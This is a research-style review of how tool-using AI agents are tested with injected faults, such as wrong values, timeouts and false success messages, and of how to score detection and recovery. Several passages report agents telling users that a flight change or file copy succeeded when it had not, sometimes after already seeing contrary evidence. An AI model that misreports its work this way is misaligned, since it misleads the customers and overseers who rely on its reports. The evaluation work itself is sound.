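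The gap between the two groups is large, but the tests were not equally demanding. An agent that receives a timeout passes if it reports the problem and makes nothing up, while one that receives two conflicting values must notice the conflict, mention it and avoid picking a side. Mazumder and Lia also adapted many of the failed-call scenarios from an existing benchmark but wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves. They advise readers to treat the findings as a hypothesis.

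The "wrong answer" category covers only results for a different question from the one the agent asked, so it contains no wrong totals or misplaced digits. Of the eight faults, the outdated value is the closest to the recipes above.

With ten scenarios per cell, small differences between agents mean little. When Mazumder and Lia ran Llama again without any remedy, its passes on wrong answers rose from 1 to 3. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) supports the broad pattern. Zheng, Wu and Chang ran seven models on 15,456 tasks, altering the tool's description, the user's request, the tool's output or the running environment. Altered output was the main source of failure.

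### Giving up a correct answer

A model may repeat a wrong search result because it doesn't know the correct answer. To distinguish this from excessive trust in the tool, Yang and colleagues first asked each question three times without a tool. For the questions a model answered correctly at least twice, they then measured how often a false result displaced the correct answer, which they call the override rate. With believable errors, this rate averaged 56.4% for web search and 33.5% for the code executor. It was 26.8% for summaries from another language model, in which the researchers had replaced one main claim with a false one.

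Without a tool, all 14 models correctly answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth. After reading altered search results, several answered "Albert II". The results gave them little chance to recover, because the injection layer removed the true answer from everything it edited. But the models had already answered correctly, and the correct answer doesn't change over time.

Models differed widely in arithmetic. GPT-5.4 mini solved 93% of the problems alone, yet it gave up about half of its correct answers when the code executor contradicted them. Gemini 3.7 Flash was about as accurate and gave up 7%. On a smaller set of 90 search questions, the researchers tested four stronger models:

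| Model | Adopted the false answer (%) | Gave up a correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2 | 40.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9 | 34.9 |

The second column is based on few questions, so its uncertainty is wide. For Claude Sonnet 5, the 95% interval runs from 13.6% to 54.5%. The sample is too small to rank the four models, but it shows that larger models have the problem too.

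Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi found the same weakness in mathematics, with Claude models and only one false tool result per problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 solved every scored problem when the tools worked. With a false result, Haiku solved 21 of 29 and Sonnet 22 of 27. The models could have found the error by calling the tool again, which would have returned the true value, or by recomputing the problems, which they describe as easy enough to do mentally. However, the prompt discouraged recomputing by telling the models to use the tools rather than calculate by hand.

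Some models kept the tool's answer even when their reasoning had noted a problem with it. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning that Qwen3-235B produced before it adopted a wrong result from the code executor. In 96% of these runs the reasoning mentioned a conflict or something suspicious, and in 64% it mentioned the correct value, but the model still used the tool's.

### When ignoring the tool is the error

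All of these tests count following the tool as a failure, but *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) counts it as correct. The benchmark has 750 trap tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, in which the tool's value contradicts what a model probably remembers. In one example, a stock-price tool returns $247.83 when the model's training data suggests about $180, and the model must answer $247.83 to pass.

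In the main comparison, 17 of the 19 models each called the tool and then disregarded its value in 0.7% to 5.5% of trap tasks. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 11% and Llama 3.1 8B in 30%. A more common failure was not making a valid tool call, which happened in 12% to 29% of the tasks.

The low rates of disregard don't show that the models judged the tools well. The finance prompt states that "the tool return is ground truth" and requires the model to report the value even if it seems wrong, allowing it to express doubt only afterward. The model must also answer after its first round of tool calls, so it cannot look for confirmation. A model that follows these instructions will report the tool's value. Even so, exact-match scoring put the median rate of disregard at 12% in finance, against under 1% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that share prices and market values the models remember may compete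 with the tool's figures.

Both ways of scoring concern calibrated trust, which means relying on a tool as much as its reliability warrants, although they seem to contradict each other. A model has good reason to trust its own answer to (2 + 3) × 5, because it can work the answer out and the answer never changes, but little reason to trust a share price from its training data. Search questions fall in between. Agents adopted the false answer for 59.7% of facts that never change and 76.6% of those that change quickly. Some of that extra trust is sensible, because search tools are meant for looking up recent facts.

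Whether a model should trust a tool's result over its own also depends on how often the tool fails. Suppose a model gets 90% of calculations right on its own, its calculator gets 99% right, and their errors are independent. The calculator is right and the model wrong in 0.99 × 0.10 = 9.9% of cases, while the model is right and the calculator wrong in 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.9%. When they disagree, the odds therefore favour the calculator by 11 to 1. If the calculator is wrong half the time, these figures become 5% and 45%, and the odds favour the model by 9 to 1.

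An agent in a fault-injection test usually doesn't know which of these situations it is in. If its tools have almost always worked, deferring to them is reasonable, even though an agent that does so will score badly on a test in which every result is false. But when the agent can check a result by redoing the sum or consulting another source, that is better than relying on the tool's track record.

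A test of only one side rewards an agent for treating every tool result the same way. An agent that ignored every result would score as well with the broken calculator as with no tool, but it would fail every trap in ToolFailBench. One that always called the tool and repeated its value would pass every trap but get every broken-calculator question wrong. ToolFailBench's 250 control tasks don't correct for this, because none of them contains a false value. They test whether a model calls a tool it doesn't need, for example when explaining dollar-cost averaging. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 98% of them.

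An evaluator needs true results as well as false ones to catch both policies. Sun and colleagues included equal numbers of each in their accept-or-reject test. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi found that an agent required to review its work flagged a correct result as wrong once in 31 problems for each model. The true results should be as surprising as the false ones, because an agent that distrusts only surprising values will accept every ordinary true result.

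The stock-price example can be turned into such a pair. In both versions, the quote tool returns $247.83 to a model that has memorized a price of $180. In the first, the price history shows the share climbing to $247 over the past year, so the quote is right. In the second, the share closed at $181 yesterday and no news explains a jump. An agent has to check the price history to pass both versions, because always accepting the quote fails the second and always relying on the memorized price fails the first.

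## Checking that the agent could have caught the wrong value

An error message shows that something went wrong, so an agent that ignores one has made a mistake. But an agent can catch a wrong value only if the value contradicts something else the agent sees or could look up, as the shop's false total contradicts the item prices. Otherwise even a careful agent will repeat the value, and the run shows only that the error spread from the tool to the answer.

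Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, tested agents on wrong values that nothing in the tool's reply contradicted. Five models looked up computed energies of molecules, and the lookup occasionally returned a wrong one. Agents used the wrong value in 681 of the 702 cases in which the record showed what they did with it. An agent has nothing to compare a figure such as −46.2465 electronvolts with, and the researchers call the lack of checking "a structural limit rather than a lapse". The same agents also had a faulty calculator. On school arithmetic, three of the models re-ran 41% to 70% of the corrupted calculations, but on the chemistry questions no model re-ran any. Testing only one of the two tasks would have led an evaluator to misjudge how careful these models are.

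Whether the agent could have caught the wrong value matters most when the evaluator wants to accuse it of wrongdoing. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deceptive behaviour, does not count reliance on an "unknowably corrupted response" as sufficient evidence of deception. In one of its cases, a tool labels a new subscription monthly, but a warning mentions a yearly charge of $140 and the subscription history confirms it. An agent that reports a monthly subscription contradicts evidence it could see.

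### What counts as counterevidence

Xincheng He and colleagues built *SSCBench* to tell these situations apart. Their term for information that shows an injected value to be false is counterevidence, and it has to meet five conditions. Applied to the false total of $48.50 for order 4417, they rule out a good deal that looks relevant:

| Condition | Requirement | What would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
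| Authority | The source is at least as authoritative on this fact as the false reply | The customer's memory of paying about $85 |
| Same entity | It concerns the same thing | The total of order 4432 |
| Scope | It concerns the same state or request | An invoice from before the customer added a shirt |
| Independence | The injection did not alter it to match | A repeated lookup, if the layer returns $48.50 every time |
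| Sufficiency | Together with what the agent already knows, it contradicts the false value | Today's catalogue price, since prices change |

The items and the shipping charge in the order record meet all five conditions. They are independent of the false total even though they arrive in the same reply, because independence depends on where the information comes from, not which message carries it. Sufficiency depends on what the agent knows, so a code in the record that means "two shirts" doesn't count toward it if only the evaluator knows that meaning.

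*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies the condition about entities to refunds. An agent that reads the amount of one charge, $49.99, has learned nothing about a second charge, even if the two amounts are the same.

Agents get these conditions wrong even without an injected fault. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) asked agents to copy a file to another site in a live data service and confirm that it had arrived. In 21 of 56 runs, the agent reported the copy as complete when it had not arrived within 30 seconds, a limit the prompt did not mention. In 20 of those 21 runs, the agent had checked something first. Four agents read the size of the whole directory instead of the file (wrong entity), and five took the service's acceptance of the transfer job as proof of arrival (not sufficient). In five more runs, the file arrived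 late. Only six agents looked in the right place, found nothing and reported success anyway.

### A flight change that never happened

The other part of the protocol concerns timing. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move a reservation to a different flight. The injection layer suppresses the update but returns "status: success". In run A, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed, then re-reads the reservation and finds the old flight. In run B, the agent re-reads the reservation, which still shows the old flight, before telling the customer that the flight has changed.

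He and colleagues record four times in each run:

| Time | Event | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| T_F | The false message reaches the agent | Step 1 | Step 1 |
| T_E | The counterevidence reaches the agent | Step 3 | Step 2 |
| T_S | The agent first says or does something that depends on the fact | Step 2 | Step 3 |
| T_U | The agent first treats the false value as true | Step 2 | Step 3 |

Both runs count as adoption, and a score based on the final answer might not distinguish them. But the agent in run A made its false claim before checking, whereas the agent in run B had already seen the correct value. These are different faults and need different remedies.

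T_S and T_U can differ. An agent that writes "The system reports success, but I still need to confirm it" is using the message without treating it as true, which sets T_S but not T_U. The researchers use T_S for most comparisons because it also exists in runs where the agent resists the false value, while T_U exists only in runs where the agent adopts it. Re-reading the reservation does not by itself count as a use.

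Before a case enters the benchmark, somebody has to show that the agent could have learned the truth in time. This means finding at least one sequence of calls, starting when the false message arrives, for which T_E < T_S. For the flight change, one call that re-reads the reservation is enough. The sequence has to run in the faulted environment, with the agent's own tools and permissions, and with arguments the agent could have known. A clean run can't show this, because the fault may have hidden the evidence along with the value. If nobody finds such a sequence, the case is left out, even though one may exist.

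If the agent changes the same reservation again before re-reading it, the record no longer shows what the suppressed request did. He et al. therefore match each read to one request, using the request's reservation, flights, cabin and payment method.

### False success messages in ordinary tools

Some common programs report success when they have done nothing. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied commands that ask a question before they act, such as a file deletion that waits for a "yes". Seven of the eight harnesses tested close the program's input when no terminal is attached, so the program reads an end-of-file mark where it expected an answer. With input closed, 18 of 156 such commands (11.5%) returned the code for success without performing the action. One was the clean-up command of Docker, a tool for running packaged software, which removed nothing. The 11.5% is not a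 rate for commands in general, because the study selected commands that ask questions.

Benchmarks can contain false success messages before anyone injects a fault. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, found one in MedAgentBench, which simulates an electronic health record. When an agent tries to write to the record, it receives the message "POST request accepted and executed successfully", but no code performs the write. The benchmark's makers documented this deliberate simplification in their paper, but not anywhere the agent can read. If researchers injected faults into MedAgentBench, the unmodified runs they used for comparison would already contain this false message.

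An agent that trusts a false success message may stop immediately. In one test from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return on a shopping site and received a forged success code from the network. It declared the task finished at the fifth step without opening the order's status page.

### Four faults, five models

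*SSCBench* uses the airline and shop environments of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark with simulated users. The researchers drew up 602 candidate cases from four faults and screened each fault's list in a fixed order until they had 30 admissible cases, 120 in all. DeepSeek Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna attempted each of their cases three times, and GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 attempted theirs once. A model received a faulted case only if it had first solved the clean version. This gave 1,191 faulted runs, and the fault reached the agent in all but two.

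The main results come from each model's first attempt at each case:

| Fault | Where the counterevidence is | Saw it before first use | Adopted the false value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return date moved earlier | The outbound flight, in the same reply | 149 of 149 | 149 of 149 |
| Payment type switched | The payment identifier, in the same reply | 150 of 150 | 89 of 150 |
| Option of an ordered item swapped | The product record | 40 of 91 | 47 of 58 |
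| Flight change reported but not made | The reservation, read again afterwards | 57 of 141 | 101 of 141 |

(The adoption figure for swapped options leaves out control cases, which is why it covers fewer runs.)

The altered return date gives the clearest evidence that agents overlook contradictions in the replies they receive. The false date was earlier than the departure date in the same reply, yet all five models adopted it every time. An evaluator who saw only the 100% adoption rate might have concluded that the fault was too well hidden to catch. The payment fault also came with counterevidence in the same reply, but there agents resisted the false value in 41% of runs. So knowing that a reply contained counterevidence was not enough to predict how agents would respond. Because the two faults concern different facts, the gap doesn't show which feature of the evidence made the difference.

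To catch a swapped option, the agent must connect two records. Suppose an order lists a blue lamp, but the customer bought a red one. The product record shows which variant number is red, but the agent also needs to know the variant number of the customer's lamp. Agents adopted the false option in 15 of 25 runs when they had retrieved both pieces of information before first using the option, and in 32 of 33 runs when the second piece arrived too late. Under a stricter rule for including cases, the counts were 6 of 13 and 16 of 16, which is a difference in the same direction but based on few runs.

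### Who looked before speaking

The unmade flight change shows why an adoption rate needs the timing beside it. Of the 101 runs that adopted the false success message, 17 had received counterevidence before first use, 27 received it afterwards, and 57 never did. The models differed sharply in when they saw the unchanged reservation:

| Model | Runs | Before first use | Afterwards | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
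| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Terra and V4 Pro both adopted the false message in every run, so a leaderboard would rank them equal. But Terra usually checked the message after relying on it, while V4 Pro never checked. We can learn little from either result about whether the model disregards evidence, because V4 Pro never saw any before relying on the message and Terra did only twice. Luna always re-read the reservation first and adopted the message once. DeepSeek Flash did disregard evidence. It accounts for at least 13 of the 17 runs in which the agent had already seen the old flight and still treated the change as made.

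Across the models, agents adopted the wrong value in all 84 runs without timely counterevidence and in 17 of the 57 runs with it. Much of this difference follows from the setup, because an agent that has read only "success" has little reason to say anything different.

Counterintuitively, the agents in these runs that had seen the truth before their first error were less likely to drop the false claim later. Of those 17 agents, 14 still endorsed it at the end, while 26 of the 27 that saw the truth only after their first error had dropped it. Plausibly, agents that look after making the claim do so to check it, and so take in what they find, while agents that have already read past the contradiction have no reason to return to it. Even when an agent drops the claim, a customer may already have cancelled a hotel because of the supposed new flight, and a correction alone would not undo that.

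Agents re-read the reservation partly because a cue in the interface prompted them to. He and colleagues removed the cue and repeated 115 runs with four of the models, leaving the models and the fault unchanged. The number of runs in which agents re-read the reservation fell from 61 to 18, and the number in which they re-read it before first using the wrong value fell from 54 to 0. Adoption of the wrong value rose from 76 runs (66%) to all 115. Many papers would not mention this detail of the interface.

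Even with the interface fixed, when an agent sees the counterevidence can vary between runs of the same case. Three models repeated their cases, and in 11 of 89 combinations of model and case, the counterevidence appeared before the agent first used the wrong value in one run and late or never in another.

### Checks that return the same error

When an agent checks a result and still gets it wrong, what an evaluator can conclude depends on whether the check was independent of the corruption. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin corrupted what data-analysis tools returned but left the underlying tables intact. In one experiment, agents got a second attempt at 24 questions after a first attempt on false data, with each question run twice. With clean evidence, 48 of 48 second attempts succeeded, compared with 0 of 48 when every relevant field was corrupted again.

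A larger experiment corrupted later results with a set probability, so a check could return either correct or corrupted data. The scoring program found 101 runs in which an agent made a relevant check and still adopted the false answer. In 78 of them, every check had also returned corrupted data, so the agent had not ignored a correct result. The other 23 included at least one unaltered result, but in only one of those could the program identify the correct answer in what the agent had read.

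Tao and Yin check for impossible tasks before running any model. For each task, a script makes a fixed set of calls, confirms that the false result arrives and changes the conclusion, and then tries to recover the right answer from the raw data. The script received an unambiguous false result in 119 of 131 tasks and recovered the right answer in all 119.

### Can a program find these events?

Reading transcripts by hand is slow, so evaluators often ask a language model to judge them. He and colleagues compared several automatic methods with human reviewers. Three people independently read 120 faulted runs, and a fourth settled their disagreements. In 86 runs, all three marked a step where the agent first relied on the false value, and they chose the same step in 84 of those runs, so the step is clear enough for people to find. The reviewers judged that the agent had adopted the false value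 in 88 of the 120 runs.

| Method | Adopted runs found (%) | False alarms in faulted runs without adoption | Exact step of first faulty reliance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format checker | 0 | 0 of 32 | 0 |
| Model judge with the transcript | 56 | 15 of 22 | 34 |
| The same judge, also told what the fault was and what refutes it | 83 | 16 of 20 | 49 |
| AgentRx, a tool for diagnosing agent failures, adapted to the task | 82 | 16 of 30 | 51 |
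| Rules learned from clean data | 84 | 29 of 32 | 0 |

The third column covers fewer than 32 runs where a judge gave no verdict. It shows that these methods detect a fault in a run and then label the run as an adoption, even when the agent resisted. They mostly did not flag clean runs. The two best methods have an F1 score, which combines missed cases with false alarms, of 0.82. But 73% of the runs were adoptions, so a program that answered "adopted" every time would score 0.85.

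The judge's errors also depend on whether the agent received counterevidence, which is what the evaluation is studying. AgentRx detected 93% of adoptions when counterevidence had arrived in time, 90% when it came late, and 9% when it never came. When nothing in the transcript contradicts the success message, the judge has little more to go on than the agent did. An evaluator who relied on the judge would conclude that agents mainly fail when the truth is available, because the judge misses most of the other failures.

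Other studies of false success reports also found that transcripts are a weak basis for judging success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested how well five judge models, with five prompts, could tell real from false success on τ²-bench. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. Orzechowski and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 judge their file transfers. It accepted none of the 23 failures, but only 13 of the 33 successes. Checking the service's actual state when the agent reported led to only one error in 56 runs. On a second task, deleting a file everywhere, the same method passed 9 of 16 failures, because a single early check can miss remaining copies.

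Fault injection has an advantage over these judges because the injection layer logs what it changes. The measuring program from He and colleagues uses that log and a written definition of the counterevidence for each fault. In 111 of 120 runs, it agreed with the reviewers on whether the agent adopted the wrong value, and in 66 of 70, it agreed on whether the counterevidence appeared before the agent first used that value.

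### A checklist for designing a wrong value

1. Write down the false statement in one sentence, with the thing it concerns and the moment it describes.
2. Name the observation that refutes it, and test that observation against the five conditions. If no observation qualifies, use the case only to measure how errors spread.
3. Run the task without a fault and confirm that every tool does what it reports doing.
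4. Replay the task up to the false reply, then continue by hand with the agent's tools until the truth appears, before anything depends on the false value. Keep the transcript.
5. Make sure the layer leaves the refuting source alone on every later call. If the service updates slowly, find out how long a true change takes to appear.
6. Decide whether the truth arrives with the false value, is already in the context or needs another call, and report these cases separately.
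7. Keep any wording that invites a second look identical across models, and publish it.
8. Add a matched version in which the other source agrees with the false value. In *SSCBench*, this raised adoption of the false success message from 47 to 56 of 56 runs, which indicates that some agents had been using the counterevidence.
9. Report adoption with the number of runs in which counterevidence came before first use, came later or never came.

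### What the order of events cannot settle

With the swapped options and the unmade flight change, what the agent chose to look up determined when it saw counterevidence, so the groups that saw it early, late or never are not comparable samples. A cautious model may both check early and resist false values, which could make the evidence look more powerful than it is. For this reason, He and colleagues call their comparisons by arrival time descriptive, not causal. Removing the cue was a controlled change, and it shows that the cue matters. It doesn't prove that the cue worked only by making the evidence arrive earlier, since the same words might also make an agent more wary.

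To measure how evidence affects an agent, an experimenter has to control the evidence. Lin and colleagues did so with three agents on 43 tasks in which certain facts had to hold before the agent acted. When they withheld a decisive record, the share of runs in which the agent acted fell by 37 to 45 percentage points, but agents still acted about half the time. In 22 of the tasks, they altered the record to contradict a requirement, and the share fell by 55 to 70 points. These drops measure the effect of making evidence available, since the agents still chose whether to read it. To measure the effect of the evidence itself, an evaluator could attach the true record to the reply in a random half of the runs.

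Information can also be in the context without the model having taken it in. The protocol also ignores what a model already knows, because an agent's own statements cannot count as counterevidence. The override rate in Yang and colleagues' study of overreliance counts only questions the model can answer on its own, so it is the better test when the wrong value is a sum or a well-known fact.

The admission rule establishes that an agent could have discovered the truth, but not that it had a reason to check. The chemistry agents could have discovered it too, because each lookup had only a 15% chance of corruption. A repeated call would usually have returned a different figure, and a third would usually have shown which was right. Agents repeated a corrupted lookup in only 2 of 718 cases. Calling that careless implies that an agent should repeat every lookup, which would at least double the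 number of calls. It is easier to argue that an agent should re-read a reservation after changing it, since this takes one call and can save a customer from missing a flight. The evaluator has to state how much checking the task requires, because the order of events doesn't determine that.

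## Scoring whether the agent noticed, changed course and recovered

A single success rate can favour the worse of two agents. Iannillo and colleagues had a language model grade each run from 0 to 10 on several criteria. When a map search kept failing, one agent told the user that it couldn't query the tool and offered to try another approach. It scored 0 on every criterion. Another agent did unit conversions from memory without calling a tool, so no fault reached it, and it scored 9.3 for task completion. When the researchers gave no credit to answers with little or no suitable tool use, the measured drop in task fulfilment under faults grew from 58% to 63%.

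A success rate also combines failures that need different remedies. An agent that misses a wrong total needs a check on its data, but one that notices the error and cannot find the right total needs another source. *SSCBench* showed that two runs with the same fault and outcome can still differ in what the agent had seen by then.

### Five separate measures

Kraishan scores each run on five measures, all of which can mislead if read alone:

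| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | What the agent writes next treats the tool result as a problem | An agent that retries without comment counts as not noticing |
| Changed next action | The first action after the fault differs from the failed call in tool or arguments | After a timeout on a lookup, repeating the same call is correct |
| Recovery | The environment ends in the same state as in a clean run by the same model | The clean run may have been wrong too |
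| Repeated calls | The agent calls the same tool at least three times in a row after the fault | Reading three files in a row also counts |
| Extra steps | Steps used, minus the average for clean runs of the same model and task | A run that hits the step limit looks cheaper than it would have been |

A changed next action is especially hard to interpret without the detection score. An agent that accepts a wrong total and moves on to its next task has changed its action without noticing the error. But an agent that loses a tool has to do something different. The evaluator should therefore decide for each fault whether a changed action is the right response.

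### When two end states match

To score recovery, Kraishan compares the public fields of the simulated environment at the end of the faulted run with the same fields at the end of a reference run:

```
agreement = reference fields with the same value in both runs
            ÷ all reference fields

recovered = 1 if agreement is exactly 1, otherwise 0
```

Suppose the shop's environment has five fields: orders, refunds, stock, tickets and messages. The agent issues the correct refund but words its message to the customer differently from the clean run. Four of the five fields match, so agreement is 0.8 and the run counts as not recovered under the strict rule. This rule catches an agent that issues a second refund, but it also penalises harmless differences in wording. An evaluator can reduce this problem by grading free text separately from the other fields.

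The score compares the outcome of the faulted run with that of the same model's clean run, rather than with the benchmark's answer, so that a task the model could never do isn't counted as a failure caused by the fault. But a model that makes the same mistake in both runs counts as having recovered, so a high score means that the fault left the outcome unchanged, whether or not that outcome was right.

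### Detection in 1,920 trials

Kraishan drew 24 multi-step tasks at random from 312 suitable ones, balancing them across environments such as file systems, trading accounts and travel bookings. The median task had five user requests. Six models attempted them: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3. Each model ran every task twice under each of five conditions: no fault, a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter and a plausible wrong value. This gave 1,440 trials. Another 480 trials used the two Claude configurations with a line added to the prompt, for a total of 1,920. The system prompt for all agents included an instruction to keep working towards the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly, so they had some warning.

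A language model judged detection. It saw one tool call, the result and what the agent said next, but not whether the run contained a fault. In clean runs it judged a call from the middle of the run. Even when that call had succeeded, agents treated the result as a problem 26.8% of the time, which gives a false-alarm rate to subtract:

| Condition | Runs | Detected (%) | 95% interval | Points above false alarms |
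|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 306 | 26.8 | 17.8–36.5 | – |
| Timeout | 379 | 91.6 | 88.0–94.5 | 64.8 |
| Missing tool | 273 | 91.2 | 86.5–95.2 | 64.4 |
| Renamed parameter | 284 | 91.2 | 86.3–95.4 | 64.4 |
| All loud faults | 936 | 91.3 | 88.3–94.1 | 64.5 |
| Wrong value | 374 | 58.8 | 45.7–71.2 | 32.0 |

Loud faults look about one and a half times as noticeable as wrong values in the raw rates, but twice as noticeable after subtracting the baseline. Another method is to exclude the 26.8% of runs in which the agent would have complained anyway and calculate what share of the remaining 73.2% the fault changed. That share is 88% for loud faults (64.5 ÷ 73.2) and 44% for wrong values (32.0 ÷ 73.2).

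Both calculations assume that the false-alarm rate would have been the same at the step where the fault occurred as in the baseline calls. That is uncertain, because wrong values occurred at a median of step 2 and the baseline calls came from the middle of the run. The gap of almost 33 points between timeouts and wrong values does not depend on this assumption, and both faults occurred at the same median step.

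The three loud faults call for different responses, yet their detection rates are within half a point of each other. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message and not to the content of the result. The evidence that they respond to the error message is strong, but the claim that they don't respond to content goes too far, since agents noticed wrong values much more often than they raised false alarms. The design also didn't require a wrong value to contradict something the agent could see, so some of the 41% that agents missed may have been impossible to catch.

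### Comparing recovery with a second clean run

Two clean runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The right-hand columns below show how much each fault appears to cost if the evaluator expects perfect agreement, and how much it costs compared with a second clean run:

| Condition | Same end state (%) | Loss against 100% (points) | Loss against clean runs (points) |
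|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 63.3 | 36.7 | 0 |
| Wrong value | 60.4 | 39.6 | 2.9 |
| Timeout | 59.6 | 40.4 | 3.7 |
| Renamed parameter | 59.2 | 40.8 | 4.1 |
| Missing tool | 39.9 | 60.1 | 23.4 |

A second clean run showed a drop of 36.7 points with no fault injected, and only the missing tool lowered recovery by clearly more than this ordinary variation. An evaluator with one clean run per task would have had only the middle two columns for the four faults, and would have concluded that every fault did serious damage.

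Suppose an agent ends a task in state A with probability *p* and otherwise in state B. Two independent runs match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If the agent reaches A three times out of four, that gives 0.5625 + 0.0625, or 62.5%. A fault with no effect would therefore produce a "recovery rate" of 62.5%, the same rate at which two runs without a fault match.

Each model needs its own baseline. Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended thinking was consistent with itself in 84.4% of clean runs, compared with 41.7% for both DeepSeek models and the thinking version of Qwen3. A recovery rate of 60% would therefore be a large drop for Haiku but a puzzling improvement for the others. The pooled result depends somewhat on the analysis, since renamed parameters also caused a statistically significant drop in recovery when Kraishan adjusted for the model. The interval around the clean-run figure is 53.1%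 to 73.2%, so the study cannot rule out moderate harm from timeouts or wrong values.

Variation between clean runs is common in other settings too. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, had six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, attempt 19 tasks ten times each. The simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same call, so all the variation came from the models. To compare the order of tool calls in two runs, the study counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other:

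```
similarity = 1 − edits ÷ length of the longer sequence
```

If one run searches, reads and writes while the other only searches and writes, they differ by one edit and their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The average similarity over all pairs was 0.87. Tool arguments were less consistent, at 0.69 on a similar scale, and the final messages were identical in fewer than 5% of cases. Differences in arguments had no clear relation to whether the run was correct, which is another reason not to treat every difference from a clean run as damage.

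In 60% of the cases where two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps. In those cases, the faulted and clean runs would already differ before a later fault occurred. If the environment can save and restore its state, an evaluator can avoid this by starting both runs from the same saved point, just before the targeted call.

### Wrong values and unchanged environments

Agents missed 41% of the wrong values, yet their end states matched those of a clean run almost as often as when no values were corrupted. This is because a value the agent only reads affects what it tells the user but doesn't change the environment. If a customer asks for the total of order 4417 and the agent gives the false total of $48.50, the shop's database stays the same and the run counts as recovered. But if the customer asks for a full refund, the agent writes the false total into the refund record and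 the end states differ.

The 60.4% is therefore weak evidence of how many users received false information. To measure that, an evaluator has to grade the final answer, as Kaynar and colleagues did in RetryRealistic. When a task requires the agent to change something and report on it, the evaluator needs both scores.

It is hard to tell from Kraishan's data whether noticing a fault helps an agent recover, because both noticing and recovery depend on the fault. Overall, agents recovered in 55.6% of runs when they noticed the fault and 55.7% when they didn't. They usually noticed loud faults, but recovered from them in only 53.7% of runs on average, because that group includes the missing tool. They often missed wrong values, which didn't change the end state. Among runs with the same fault, the odds of recovery were 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed. Adjusting for the model as well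 reduced this to 1.3 times, which could be due to chance.

A changed next action is also a poor proxy for recovery, because the models with extended reasoning changed course more often than those without it but did not recover more often.

### Repeated calls and the step limit

The study's effort measures show costs that the end state conceals:

| Condition | Same tool 3+ times in a row (%) | Identical call 3+ times (%) | Hit the step limit (%) | Extra steps |
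|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | – | – | 23.2 | +0.01 |
| Timeout | 21.4 | 1.1 | 24.8 | +0.53 |
| Wrong value | 22.2 | 0.8 | 25.9 | +0.56 |
| Missing tool | 12.5 | 1.1 | 29.3 | +1.47 |
| Renamed parameter | 17.6 | 1.8 | 31.7 | +1.85 |

Agents seldom got stuck repeating an identical call. They often called the same tool again with different arguments, but the table has no figure for how often this happened in clean trials, so it cannot show how much of the repetition the faults caused. Even without a fault, an agent that has to move three files will call the same tool three times. Counting consecutive calls to the same tool from a matching point in the clean trials would provide a baseline.

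Renaming parameters barely changed the end state but added almost two steps. The true increase is probably larger, because every trial ended after 15 tool calls and nearly a third of the trials with a renamed parameter reached that limit. The limit can also turn a delay into a failure if a fault uses up the calls an agent needed to finish. An evaluator can check for this by taking the trials that reached the limit and rerunning them with a higher one.

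Time limits can also make a slow model look worse at handling faults. Iannillo and colleagues gave each run 3,000 seconds. Under faults, the larger of their two models failed to finish 20 of 225 runs and the smaller one failed to finish 10. All but two of the larger model's unfinished runs ran out of time rather than turns. The larger model also writes longer outputs, so part of the difference may reflect its speed on that hardware rather than how it handles faults. The task-completion score fell by 60% with unfinished runs scored as zero and by 57% with them left out, so this choice made little difference to the overall result.

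### Counting only tasks the agent can do

Comparing end states leaves open whether the agent could do the task at all. In UndoBench, Sah and colleagues pair each faulted run with a clean run that has the same random seed, and check both against the task's goal. For *N* pairs, let *D* be the number with a successful clean run, *S* the number with a successful faulted run and *B* the number in which both succeeded:

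```
clean success         = D ÷ N = 2,406 ÷ 2,880 = 83.5%
success under faults  = S ÷ N = 1,124 ÷ 2,880 = 39.0%
conditional recovery  = B ÷ D = 1,124 ÷ 2,406 = 46.7%
```

The middle figure includes 474 pairs in which the agent failed even without a fault. Conditional recovery excludes these pairs, so it comes closer to measuring the fault's effect.

This measure implicitly compares the agent with a 100% success rate, which would be unfair if clean successes were partly luck. In these data, *S* and *B* are equal, so none of the 474 agents that failed the clean run succeeded under the fault, though a few should have if luck had decided many of the outcomes. The two small Llama models ran at a low sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices less random, while Kraishan's models ran at a much higher one. An evaluator with more variable agents should run a second clean trial and report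 how often agents that succeeded in the first succeed again.

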